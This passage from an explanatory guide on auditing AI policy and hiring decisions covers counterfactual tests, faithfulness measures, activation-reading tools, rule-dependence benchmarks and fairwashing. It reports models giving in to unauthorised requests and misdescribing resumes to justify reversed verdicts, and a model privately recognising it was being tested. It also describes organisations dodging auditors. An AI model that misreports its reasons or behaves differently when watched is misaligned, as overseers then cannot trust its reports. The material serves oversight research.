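Changing a resume sometimes affected a model's score but not its verdict. The model MiniMax-M3 gave the basic resume for a software engineer an average score of 72 out of 100. Removing three required qualifications, including experience with SQL databases, lowered the average to 59.5. But when the model had to choose between shortlisting and rejecting, it shortlisted every version every time. A rationale that credited the shortlisting to the required skills would have cited factors that did not decide it. Auditors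 should record both the score and the verdict when they can, since the score shows whether a change affected the model's assessment even if the verdict stays the same.

The researchers also changed details that should not matter. Surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes made no statistically significant difference overall, but individual gaps could be large. For one IT job, with two qualifications missing, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78, although both had scored 85 with the full resume. Roy and colleagues picked out such pairs afterwards and also found gaps in the opposite direction, so these may be noise. Running the same pair repeatedly would help show whether they are.

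The order of the resumes had a clearer effect. All four models chose the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate's resume came second. Two of them did so less than half the time when it came first. A rationale for such a choice would probably discuss the candidates' skills and not the order, so the auditor has to test the order separately.

### What a consistency check can establish

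The second half of the hiring audit examined whether a model's stated reasons stayed consistent with the resume when someone requested a different decision. Some requests came from users who had no authority to make exceptions, and others were written into the resumes. Roy and colleagues compared 2,191 pairs of decisions, one made without a request and the other with a request for the opposite result.

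In 93 pairs the model gave in to the request and reversed its decision, and all 93 had a new problem in the justification, such as listing a missing qualification as met. Because the resume had not changed, the model had to misdescribe it, contradict itself or treat the request as valid to justify the opposite decision. In the other 2,098 pairs the decision held, but 8 of the justifications (0.4%) still developed a problem, which an auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed.

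Roy and colleagues use "fidelity" for this agreement between the decision, the reasons, the resume and the permissions in force. They state that the audit does not establish whether an explanation represents what happened inside the model. Inconsistency rules out a justification as a sound account of the decision, but a consistent justification may still omit the real cause. For example, MiniMax-M3's rationale could accurately list the software engineer's qualifications and recommend shortlisting without contradiction, even though the model would have shortlisted the person without three of those qualifications.

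Consistency checks are still worth running because they don't require changing the case. An organisation can apply them to every decision and save the counterfactual tests for a sample. The checks also depend on how the organisation keeps its records. If an authorised manager waives a requirement, the record should show a waiver, not a qualification the applicant lacks, so that a later reader can tell an exception from an error.

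### Remove the cited passage, or keep only that passage

When a rationale cites a passage, the auditor can measure how much the verdict depended on it. Two measures are in common use:

comprehensiveness = p(verdict | full input) − p(verdict | input without the cited passage)

sufficiency = p(verdict | full input) − p(verdict | cited passage only)

Here p is the probability that the system gives its original verdict on that input. Only the case file changes, while the policy and the question stay the same. A faithful citation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the passage makes the verdict less likely. Its sufficiency should be close to zero, because the passage alone supports the verdict almost as well as the whole file does. Confusingly, a *low* sufficiency score means that the passage is sufficient.

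Suppose a system finds a violation and cites page 6 of the contract log, which gives the 400 days. The invented probabilities below show four possible results.

| Invented result | Full file | Without page 6 | Page 6 only | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
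| D | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

In A, the verdict depended on page 6, as stated in the rationale. In B, it depended on the rest of the file, perhaps on the description of a careless firm. In C, either page 6 or another source was enough, such as an email that repeated the 400 days. The auditor can check this by removing both. In D, the verdict depended on page 6 together with something else, such as the date on which the firm stopped needing the data, and the rationale should have cited that too.

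Some systems report probabilities, but many return only a verdict. For those, the auditor can estimate the probability by running each version 100 times and counting the "violation" verdicts. If the model reasons before it answers, each run must generate the reasoning again, because the verdict is nearly certain once the reasoning has concluded "violation". With 100 runs per version, a difference between 0.95 and 0.90 could easily be chance, but one between 0.95 and 0.15 could not.

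Cutting a page also produces an unusual file, and the system may react to the gap. Palikhe and colleagues note that it is similarly unclear how best to remove part of an input when using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each part contributed to the output. A simple control is to remove a different passage of about the same length. If that lowers the probability of "violation" as much as removing page 6 did, we learn little about page 6.

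*Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2025) applied both measures to compliance checks. The models judged whether a clause in a data processing agreement (the contract between an organisation and a company that handles data for it) matched a GDPR requirement. Four methods, including SHAP, scored how much each word mattered to that judgement. The researchers removed or kept the highest-scoring words in steps of 10% and averaged the results.

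With one model and a method called LIME, comprehensiveness averaged 0.81 when the model's prediction was correct and 0.22 when it was wrong. The highlighted words thus mattered much less in the wrong predictions, which an auditor most needs to understand. For another model, average comprehensiveness ranged from 0.30 to 0.67 depending on which of the four methods picked the words. Earlier training on legal text made no significant difference to faithfulness.

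The best average for sufficiency, 0.006, looks almost perfect only because it combines an average of 0.37 for correct predictions with −0.06 for wrong ones. On the wrong predictions, the model was slightly more confident with the highlighted words alone than with the full text. An auditor who uses these measures should therefore report correct and wrong verdicts separately.

Ikhwantri and Marijan doubt that sufficiency is reliable at the level of single words, because a few important words from a legal clause can be ambiguous on their own. They think it may work better with whole sentences or paragraphs, which are what written rationales usually cite. But their figures do not show how faithful such rationales are, because the study tested highlighting methods on models much smaller than current language models and included no rationales written by a model.

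### Translate the model's internal activity into text

The tests so far need only inputs and outputs. Some newer tools read a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Interest in these tools has grown as traces have become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team wants to catch problems that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may miss, because models now do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

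*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second estimates the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to make the estimate match the original, so the description has to carry information about what the model was computing.

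In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool showed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down. This matters for auditing policy decisions because a system that recognises planted cases may behave differently on them than on real ones, and its rationales may not reveal the difference.

Training rewards the descriptions for accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward them for being faithful or easy to interpret, so they are not transcripts of the model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but the researchers still confirmed their case studies with independent methods, such as varying the prompt.

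A second tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings and filtering out spurious words. This version picked up intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary. Lindsey says the worry that written reasoning will reveal less makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that read activations.

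Few auditors will have this kind of access to a vendor's model. An organisation that runs a downloadable model could use the code that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released, along with their trained versions for several popular models. It could also train a probe, a small classifier that detects a single property in the activations.

A reading from any of these tools shows that the model represented something, but not that it affected the verdict. If the description of a retention case includes "careless company", the model has represented the file's tone. The auditor can then rewrite the file in a neutral tone, keeping the 400 days, and see whether the verdict changes.

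## Test whether the verdict depends on the rule

A system can pass every test that changes the case without using the policy it receives. To find out whether the policy matters, the auditor has to change the rule and keep the case the same. Rule dependence is how much the verdict then changes.

### Change the rule and keep the case

1. Collect cases with known verdicts, about half of them violations, and remove any text that gives away the outcome.
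2. Run each case several times with the rule in force, and record how often the verdict changes by itself.
3. Delete the rule and run the case again.
4. Replace the rule with an unrelated one, such as a limit on gifts to staff.
5. Negate the rule's obligation, so that "must delete the data within 90 days" becomes "must not delete the data within 90 days".
6. Count the changed verdicts separately for deletion, swap and negation.

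Before running anything, the auditor should write down the correct verdict for each version. A firm that kept data for 400 days violates the original rule but complies with the gift limit and the negated rule. A firm that deleted its data after 30 days complies with the original rule and the gift limit but violates the negated rule. With no rule at all, a system ought to report that it cannot decide, or answer "compliant" if it has only two possible answers. In a balanced set of cases, a system that applied its rules perfectly would therefore change about half its verdicts when the rule is deleted or swapped, and nearly all of them when it is negated.

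Sadhu and colleagues, in *Verdict Without the Rule*, measure the share of verdicts that change. For N cases and one type of change,

change rate = (1/N) Σ 1[V(dᵢ, Rᵢ) ≠ V(dᵢ, R′ᵢ)]

where dᵢ is a case, Rᵢ its rule, R′ᵢ the altered rule and V the system's verdict. The bracketed term counts as 1 when the two verdicts differ and as 0 when they match.

### Results for five models

The researchers ran the test on 3,946 cases from OmniCompliance-100K, a collection whose verdicts come from regulatory enforcement texts. The cases cover 20 domains, from the GDPR and US health privacy law to Reddit's content rules. Four general-purpose models and one guard model, all downloadable, judged each case. The researchers could negate only rules containing "must" or "shall", which excluded three domains completely.

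| Model | Accuracy with the rule | Changed after deletion | Changed after swap | Changed after negation | Changed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 8.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.3% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

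The general-purpose models were correct about 90 to 92% of the time, yet only 7 to 9% of their verdicts changed when the rule was deleted. Qwen was slightly more accurate without the rule. Deleting it made 94 correct verdicts wrong and, judging by the change rate, corrected about 110 wrong ones.

The negation results are the most worrying. Reversing the rule should reverse most verdicts, but the four general-purpose models still gave the verdict that fitted the original rule in 80 to 90% of cases.

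A change rate needs a baseline, because two unrelated sets of verdicts would also agree some of the time. Let p be the share of "compliant" verdicts with the original rule and q the share with the altered rule. If the two verdicts on a case had nothing to do with each other, the expected change rate would be

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The first term covers verdicts that change from "compliant" to "violation", and the second covers the reverse. The baseline for the general-purpose models is 48 to 50%, far above their observed rate. A perfect system would be close to this baseline after a deletion and well above it after a negation.

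Llama Guard answered "compliant" to almost everything, with p = 0.985 and q = 0.996. Its baseline is therefore 0.985 × 0.004 + 0.996 × 0.015, or about 1.9%, and its actual rate was 1.3%. This rate is low mostly because the model nearly always gives the same answer, which also explains its 51% accuracy. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Llama Guard, because its developers trained it on 14 fixed categories of harmful content, which Sadhu and colleagues replaced with a regulatory rule.

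### Cases that give the answer away

A low change rate could reflect the cases more than the models. If a company hid a data breach from its customers for two years, most readers would guess "violation" without seeing any rule. The group's other paper, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, suggests that many OmniCompliance cases are like this. The researchers removed the field that states each case's outcome, such as a fine, and trained a simple classifier that only counts words. It still ranked a violating case above a compliant one about 93% of the time without the rule, and did slightly worse when the rule was included.

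In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu and colleagues tried to isolate the cases in which the rule matters. For each model, they kept only the cases where the verdict was correct with the rule and wrong without it, which left 94 to 187 for each general-purpose model and 49 for Llama Guard. Swapping the rule changed 73 to 100% of the verdicts in these cases. The researchers conclude that models are much more sensitive to the rule when removing it makes the verdict wrong.

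The control is weaker evidence than those percentages suggest. It includes only cases where the model had already changed its verdict once, so a second change is less surprising. Within these groups, the chance baseline rises to 67 to 72% for the general-purpose models, and only Llama-3.1-8B clearly exceeded it, at 78% against 67%. Llama Guard's 100% equals its baseline. Negation changed 33 to 52% of the general-purpose models' verdicts, although a reversed rule should matter more than an irrelevant one. Only six cases fell into the group for all four general-purpose models. Many of the others may be cases where one particular model was unsure, rather than cases that nobody could decide without the rule. An auditor would do better to have a lawyer pick cases in which a plausible change to the rule reverses the correct answer.

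The same test gave higher change rates on other material. Llama-3.3-70B changed 25.5% of its verdicts on tax and privacy questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, and 31.8% on ContractNLI, where the model judges whether a contract excerpt supports a statement. Its accuracy on the LegalBench questions was 49.7%, no better than guessing, so those changes may only reflect instability. Its accuracy on ContractNLI was 78.6%, so the changes there are better evidence that the model used the statement it had to check. Rule dependence varies with the task, so an auditor has to measure it on the organisation's own cases.

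The prompt also cut off every rule after 300 characters, or roughly 50 words. If a 90-day limit came in the third sentence, the model may never have received it, and deleting the rest of the rule would have made no difference. Sadhu and colleagues also tried a prompt that supplied the whole rule and told the model to copy out the relevant clause before answering. No model became significantly more accurate on the cases that had seemed least sensitive to the rule, and Qwen's accuracy fell by 2.8 points. But the two Llama models were already right on about 92% of those cases, so they had little room to improve. The new prompt changed both the amount of text and the instructions, so the test can't separate their effects.

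### Cross two rules with two cases

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* uses a design in which neither the rule nor the case gives away the answer. It can be built from the retention example by pairing two opposite rules with two firms:

| | Firm kept the data for 400 days | Firm deleted the data after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete within 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Keep for at least 90 days | Compliant | Violation |

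Each rule appears once with each verdict, and so does each firm. A system that ignores the rule gives a firm the same verdict in both rows, so it gets exactly two of the four right. The same happens if it ignores the firm instead. A system that picks each verdict by coin toss has a 6.25% chance (0.5⁴) of getting all four right. A score near zero therefore suggests that a system is consistently ignoring either the rule or the firm.

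Sadhu and colleagues made 200 such sets in eight regulatory domains. In one, a rule lets a bank make simplified checks on a dormant retail account below $1,000 or a dormant institutional account below $5,000. The opposing rule swaps the two limits. Both accounts in the set hold $2,500, so the system has to identify the account type, find the limit for that type and compare it with the balance. A program worked out the correct verdicts, so annotators could not disagree about them.

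AUROC in the table below is the chance that a violating case gets a higher violation score than a compliant one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| System | AUROC | All four verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| Word-counting classifier | 0.500 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
| LPG-4B, a guard that receives the rule | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Best probe trained on these sets | 0.670 | 11.0% |
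| Llama-3.1-8B, answering immediately | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning before answering | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard could not have done well, because they check for fixed categories of harm and never use the rule. The last two rows give a more useful comparison, in which the same model got no set completely right when it had to answer immediately, but got nearly three-quarters completely right when it could write out its reasoning first.

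The researchers ran the reasoning version on only 40 sets, with a 95% interval of 58.9 to 85.4%. They used one prompt and gave the model far more computation than when it answered immediately. The result shows that the sets are solvable, but not that written reasoning is necessary. Newer models can solve much harder problems without writing anything down, so a frontier model might answer these correctly straight away. An organisation that screens thousands of contracts with a small, fast model still has good reason to run the crossed test on that model.

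### Citing a clause without applying it

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) describes a guard model that receives a numbered list of rules and returns a verdict with the numbers of any rules it finds violated. An auditor might take a correct number as evidence that the guard applied that rule. Sadhu and colleagues tested this inference with 200 violations from the crossed sets, adding four irrelevant rules to each list.

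LPG flagged 182 of the violations and cited the right rule 91 to 95% of the time. When the researchers removed that rule, 44.5% of the verdicts changed to "safe". When they instead replaced it with the opposing rule, only 7.1% changed, even though the only relevant rule now allowed exactly what the case described.

Reversing a rule mattered less than removing it, which seems odd. LPG may flag a case when it finds any rule on the same subject. It would then flag a firm that kept data for 400 days whether the retention rule set a maximum or a minimum period. Random instability is a less likely explanation, because LPG gave the same verdict 92.5% of the time when the researchers only reordered the list.

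Li and colleagues had found a similar weakness in other models. They took unsafe conversations, removed just the violated rule from the list and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe". It did so 64% of the time for the general-purpose model Qwen3-4B, and 82% when that model reasoned first. The verdict changed 36% of the time for DynaGuard-8B, a guard trained specifically to apply supplied policies. DynaGuard's accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the researchers shuffled the rules. These models judged different cases from those in the LPG test, so results from the two tests can't be used to rank the guards against each other.

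Reversing the cited clause is a better check for an auditor than confirming that the citation is correct. The reversed rule should be as detailed and as relevant as the original, so that only its meaning differs.

### Newer models

Both papers by Sadhu and colleagues come from one company, Lexsi Labs, and mainly test small open models. The researchers also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on an earlier set of 208 pairs, each with one case and two opposite rules. Most of these runs scored far below the small local model. However, a model could solve those pairs just by detecting whether the rule permitted or prohibited something, so the researchers do not treat the scores as a measure of rule dependence. Other groups have run related tests on newer models.

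*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* reports a test in which models judged 200 records of AI agents' actions, first under a strict safety policy and then under a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the model. GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model tested, changed 59%. All but one of the 516 changes went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should, so these models do respond to the policy.

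The contrast with the 7 to 9% in *Verdict Without the Rule* comes partly from the choice of cases. The researchers drew half of their main sample from records that human annotators had labelled differently under strict and lenient standards, where a change of policy should matter most. A verdict that changes in the right direction may still be wrong in a particular case, since some records are unsafe under both versions of the policy.

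The study also shows why an auditor needs two controls, one that reruns the identical prompt and one that changes the policy's text but not its meaning. GPT-5.6-sol changed its verdict in 6.3% of identical reruns, so a 7% change rate after deleting a rule could be almost entirely noise. Rewording the policy had no additional effect on GPT-5.6-sol, but moving the exceptions to the front changed 9.1% more of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts than reruns did. Adding irrelevant details, such as version numbers and committee notes, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the model.

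Suppose an auditor tests 100 cases. Reversing the rule changes 40 verdicts, rewording it without changing its meaning changes 9, and rerunning the cases unchanged changes 6. About 31 of the 40 changes are due to the rule's meaning, and the report should give all three numbers.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to images. A policy for medical education may allow a photograph that a family website must block. The benchmark shows a model the same image under different policies and awards a point only if the model judges it correctly under both the permitting and the blocking policy. Random guessing would score 25%, and a system that ignored the policy would score zero.

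| Model | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, trained on matched pairs | 72.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than a coin toss, which suggests that it often gave the same answer under both policies. Ordinary scores such as F1, which combines the share of violations a system catches with the share of its flags that are right, can hide this problem. The guard GuardReasoner-VL-3B had an F1 score of 59.2 but judged only 3.2% of the pairs correctly.

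Song and colleagues trained the model in the last row from one that scored 4.8%. They used matched policies for the same image and penalized the model unless the blocking policy produced a higher violation score than the permitting one. It scored 70.4% on policies that were absent from its training, so it had learned more than a fixed list of answers. Reasoning also helped models without this training, raising Qwen3.5-35B from 18.6% to 29.8%, but the trained guard did better when it answered directly. This complicates the finding that small models need to reason before they can use a rule. Human testers agreed with the benchmark's labels only about 89% of the time.

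*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which a model receives a conversation and a full policy and must name every violated rule and no others. GPT-5.5, the best of ten frontier models, did this for 54.0% of conversations when the rules were independent of each other. The figure fell to 35.3% when the policy included exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9% when the researchers rewrote the policy around invented concepts that could not have appeared in any model's training data.

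These figures understate accuracy on individual rules, because each policy contains about 20 rules and the model must judge all of them correctly. If a model judged each rule correctly 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 20 right in 54% of cases (0.97²⁰). By the same rough calculation, 12.9% corresponds to about 90% accuracy on each rule. The drop still suggests that GPT-5.5 relied partly on familiar ideas about safety when it judged ordinary policies, although the invented terms may also have made the text harder to follow.

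When violations are rare, a change to the rules can have an important effect even if few predictions change. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave models Bluesky's moderation policy at several levels of detail. Between 95 and 96% of predictions stayed the same across the levels, but adding detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and improved F1 scores by up to 25%.

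Both results can be true because human annotators found only 2.7% of random posts unsafe. If a model flags 80 of 1,000 posts under a short policy and only 40 of those 80 under a detailed one, 96% of its verdicts are unchanged, but half of the flagged posts are no longer flagged. An auditor should therefore report the change rate separately for cases the system originally flagged. The models in this study included GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5. Llama Guard scored well below the general-purpose model it was built from, and giving it the whole policy did not close the gap.

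### What activation probes can and cannot show

Both papers from Lexsi Labs also test a simple probe of the models' activations, which the researchers call the Internal Compliance Score. They take about ten pairs of compliant and violating texts, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction d, which they scale to length 1. The score for a new text x with activation a(x) is

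score(x) = a(x) · d

A higher score means that the activation lies further towards the compliant examples.

On OmniCompliance, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.952 with the correct rule, 0.955 with no rule, and 0.955 with a rule from another domain. With the rule but no case, it dropped to 0.563. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that the probe detects a general sign of violation in the case description. On the crossed sets, it scored between 0.50 and 0.54, close to chance.

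Even the probe's score of 0.952 is weak evidence that a model has applied the law, because a direction fitted to the positive or negative tone of film reviews scored 0.914. Random directions averaged 0.714 when the researchers chose the best model layer to take readings from. Before running the experiments, the researchers had required the probe to beat such simple alternatives in at least 12 of the 20 domains, and it did so in 11.

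*Verdict Without the Rule* measures how far the score moves when the rule changes. Across the four general-purpose models, the score moved by an average of 12.8 to 22.9% of its usual size. Sadhu and colleagues interpret this as limited sensitivity to the rule in this one direction. The model could still represent the rule in another direction, at another layer, or earlier in the text.

Their data support this caution. On the 208 pairs with opposite rules, the standard probe was at chance, with an AUROC of 0.502. A more flexible probe, trained on those pairs and using the same activations, reached 0.887. The flexible probe may have detected only whether the rule permitted or prohibited something, but that is still information about the rule that the standard probe missed.

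The probe's score also did not reliably move most in the domains where the most verdicts changed, and pushing the activations along the probe's direction did not significantly improve accuracy. An organisation that runs its own model could use such a probe to choose cases for review with very little extra computation. To learn whether the rule affected a verdict, though, it still has to change the rule and run the case again.

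### Check the benchmark before trusting its score

A high score on a public benchmark does not necessarily prove that a vendor's system applies policies. Sadhu and colleagues examined seven compliance benchmarks and found that in four of them a word-counting classifier did so well that the benchmark could not show whether a system used the rule. On DynaBench, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.982 from the conversations alone. On AIReg-Bench, which has labels from human experts, it reached 0.957 from the documents alone. SafePyramid has the reverse flaw, because the text of a rule alone was enough to predict whether that rule was violated, with an AUROC above 0.90. A model could therefore predict some violations without reading the conversation, although naming the exact set of violated rules would still not be easy.

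LPG's results on DynaBench show how misleading such a benchmark can be. The guard scored 0.681 with the correct policy and 0.687 with an unrelated one, but 0.913 with no policy. The researchers think the policy took up space in LPG's limited input and pushed out parts of the conversation, which contained most of the clues. An auditor can check for this flaw with little compute by training one word-counting classifier on the cases alone and another on the rules alone. If either does well, the auditor can learn little from the benchmark's overall score about whether verdicts depend on the rules.

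The reference answers may also be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks for decisions based on written rules. In a tax task from RuleArena, the taxpayer must enter zero on the form if a subtraction gives a negative number. The program that produced the official answers skipped this step and carried forward −$1,090. It calculated a refund of $387, but following the form gives a payment of $703. A model that followed the rule was therefore marked wrong. Correcting the step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

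Scoring software can fail too. LegalBench's scorer for one set of tax questions deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as almost $26 million. After Xiao and Cai fixed this and rescored the same answers, the share accepted rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models. In a budgeting task from TheAgentCompany, another benchmark, an agent has to tell managers what their equipment will cost and whether their budget covers it. The scorer gave full marks to replies that had the right totals but the wrong conclusion about the budget. Auditors can find this kind of error by submitting answers they know are wrong.

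Some benchmarks give identical inputs conflicting labels. PolicyGuardBench has 279 groups of such inputs, so no system that gives the same answer to identical inputs can match every label. In its stricter test set, such a system would fail to match at least 61 of 11,545 labels. That is a small share, but a search for duplicates finds the problem in minutes. Xiao and Cai chose their benchmarks and many of their examples deliberately, so their findings do not show how common errors are across the field.

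DeonticBench supplies programs that apply tax law to the facts of a case. In one case, a taxpayer called Alice supports her father, Bob. The program counted Bob's $2,000 exemption twice and left out Alice's own, but the mistakes cancelled out and the final tax was right. Anyone who reused that program as an explanation, or ran it on a taxpayer with no dependants, would get the law wrong.

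## Allow for the audited party's interest in the explanation

A lender that refuses people because of their age has a motive to give another reason, since the true one would be evidence against it. Bordt and colleagues call this an adversarial context. In a cooperative context, such as when engineers debug their own model, everyone gains from a true explanation. When interests conflict, an auditor has to assume that the organisation may have chosen the explanation, the model behind it or the answers to the auditor's queries.

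### Why one explanation cannot expose a false reason

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote decision service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour. He won't admit this, so he might blame a woman's white shoes instead. She can check that her shoes are white, but not that they were the reason he turned her away.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone over 60 who earns less than €50,000, and lends to everyone else. A 62-year-old who earns €40,000 applies. To hide the age test, the lender builds a second model that ignores age but also refuses her, and gives her that model's reason: "Your income is below €50,000." This is true and consistent with the refusal, so she has no way to tell that it misrepresents how the lender decided.

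A suitable second model always exists. It must use only the lawful facts in her application and reach the same decision as the real model in her case. Since there are two possible decisions, exactly half of all conceivable models that use only lawful facts will match the real one in her case. For decision trees, the paper gives a simple procedure: delete each test of a forbidden fact and keep the branch that the applicant followed.

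A second case can expose the lie. If a 35-year-old with the same income and other lawful details got the loan, low income cannot have been the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such cases an incoherent pair and prove that any model that uses forbidden facts has at least one.

Finding two profiles that differ only in sensitive details but get different verdicts can take many queries. One experiment trained 30 small neural networks on German credit data and swapped sensitive details between real profiles. Swapping four details at once (employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign status) changed 4.25% of verdicts, but swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. To be 99% confident of finding a changed verdict, a tester would need 107 pairs in the first case and 1,704 in the second. The paper gives 160 and 2,555 for 99% confidence, but those figures correspond to 99.9%.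 A provider can obstruct such testing by limiting the number of queries or blocking a user who sends hundreds of similar applications.

The comparison also works only if the lender presents the reason as sufficient for the decision. If the lender writes only that low income "contributed", the younger applicant's loan doesn't contradict that explanation. An auditor should therefore ask for the income threshold and any exceptions, so that the stated reason is precise enough to be proved wrong.

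### Fitting a fair-looking model to an unfair one

A lender facing a group complaint needs one explanation that fits everybody in the group. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how to produce one automatically. Their program takes the real model's verdicts on the complainants and searches for a short list of if-then rules that minimises

(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λK

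Here, error is the share of cases in which the rules and the real model give different verdicts, unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable verdicts, and K is the number of rules. A higher β gives a list that looks fairer but matches the real model less closely. The program returns many candidate lists, and the company picks the most convenient one.

In a test on US census data, the real model predicted who earned more than $50,000, with a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The chosen rules agreed with it in 90.8% of cases but had a gap of only 5.8 points. A tool that ranks inputs by importance placed gender second for the real model and last for the rules. Individual complaints were even easier to answer. For every rejected woman whose case they tried, the researchers found rules that also rejected her and showed no gender gap among people like her.

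Rules can agree with the real model on 90.8% of verdicts and still understate the gap between groups by 7 points. That takes changing only about 7% of the verdicts in one group, or less than 4% of all verdicts if the groups are the same size. The cases to examine are therefore those where the rules and the real model disagree. If most are women whom the real model refused and the rules would accept, the explanation leaves out the discrimination.

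Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such rules can carry over to people who had not yet complained, and even to other models. An auditor therefore can't treat a good fit on new cases as proof that an explanation is honest.

### Test the explanation or test the decisions

Bordt and colleagues object that an organisation can pick whichever post-hoc explanation suits it. The strength of this objection depends on how many explanations are available. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different changes for each person that would have reversed the decision. An organisation can also influence the explanation through its choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed.

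They also argue that checking explanations wastes an auditor's time. To find out whether an explanation has anything to do with the decisions, the auditor must be able to query the system. With that access, she can test the decisions directly and ignore the explanations.

This argument is persuasive for discrimination, which an auditor can measure without stated reasons. It is less persuasive where the law requires a true explanation, as in CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet, because the explanation must then be audited too. Explanations may also save work. *XAudit* (2022) reports that they considerably reduced the average number of queries an audit needed in its experiments, but leaves open what happens when the explanations are wrong.

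### What researchers have answered since

Applicants who cannot query the system could pool their letters and check each explanation against other people's decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, show that the number of letters needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the smallest share of people that any of the explanations covers. Among 10,000 letters, about 100 can be used to check an explanation that covers 1% of applicants, but probably none besides the applicant's own would fall under an explanation that covers one in a million.

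Explanations of complex models can be that narrow. In one constructed example with d input features, a reasonably accurate explanation of a common type covers at most 3^(1−d) of cases, or less than one in a billion for 20 features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Pooling looks more promising for written policies, where a reason such as "kept the data for more than 90 days" applies to many cases.

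Cryptography can prevent the lender's trick of explaining a second model. Under *ExpProof* (2025), an organisation publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one model and one set of explanation settings. Each explanation comes with a proof that the agreed method was applied correctly, and the model stays secret. But the organisation can still choose a convenient model or method before it commits.

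One weakness of direct queries is that an organisation may recognise the auditor. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The platform therefore appeared to the regulators to have fewer scam ads than it did.

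An organisation may need to falsify very few answers to hide a gap between groups. In an audit of 400 cases split evenly between two groups, changing two answers hides a gap of one percentage point. Godinot and colleagues propose making the organisation answer a larger pool, say 2,000 cases, and using cryptography to let the auditor read 400 of the answers without revealing which. The organisation would then have to change at least ten answers to hide the same gap across the pool, and more to be confident of passing whichever 400 the auditor reads. The auditor also includes a few cases whose true answers she already knows. In simulations, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detecting cheating, but the chance stayed very small in a dataset where one group made up only 8% of cases.

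The known answers must come from a source the organisation does not control. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) uses the auditor's own expectations about which answers are likely, and *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) uses a second source of data, which may contain errors. Decision letters that real customers received would be a natural source.

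An organisation can also avoid lying altogether by choosing a model for the verdicts it gives. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, trained thousands of models on each of four datasets, varying ordinary choices such as the model type and how to clean the data. For 38.4% of defendants in a dataset on reoffending, at least one model reversed the decision while scoring within 1% of the reference model's error. In a home-equity credit dataset, the figure was 12.8%. Editing a finished model's parameters by hand could reverse almost any single decision. What an auditor can detect depends on her access:

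| The auditor receives | Hand-edited model | Cherry-picked model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Passes | Passes |
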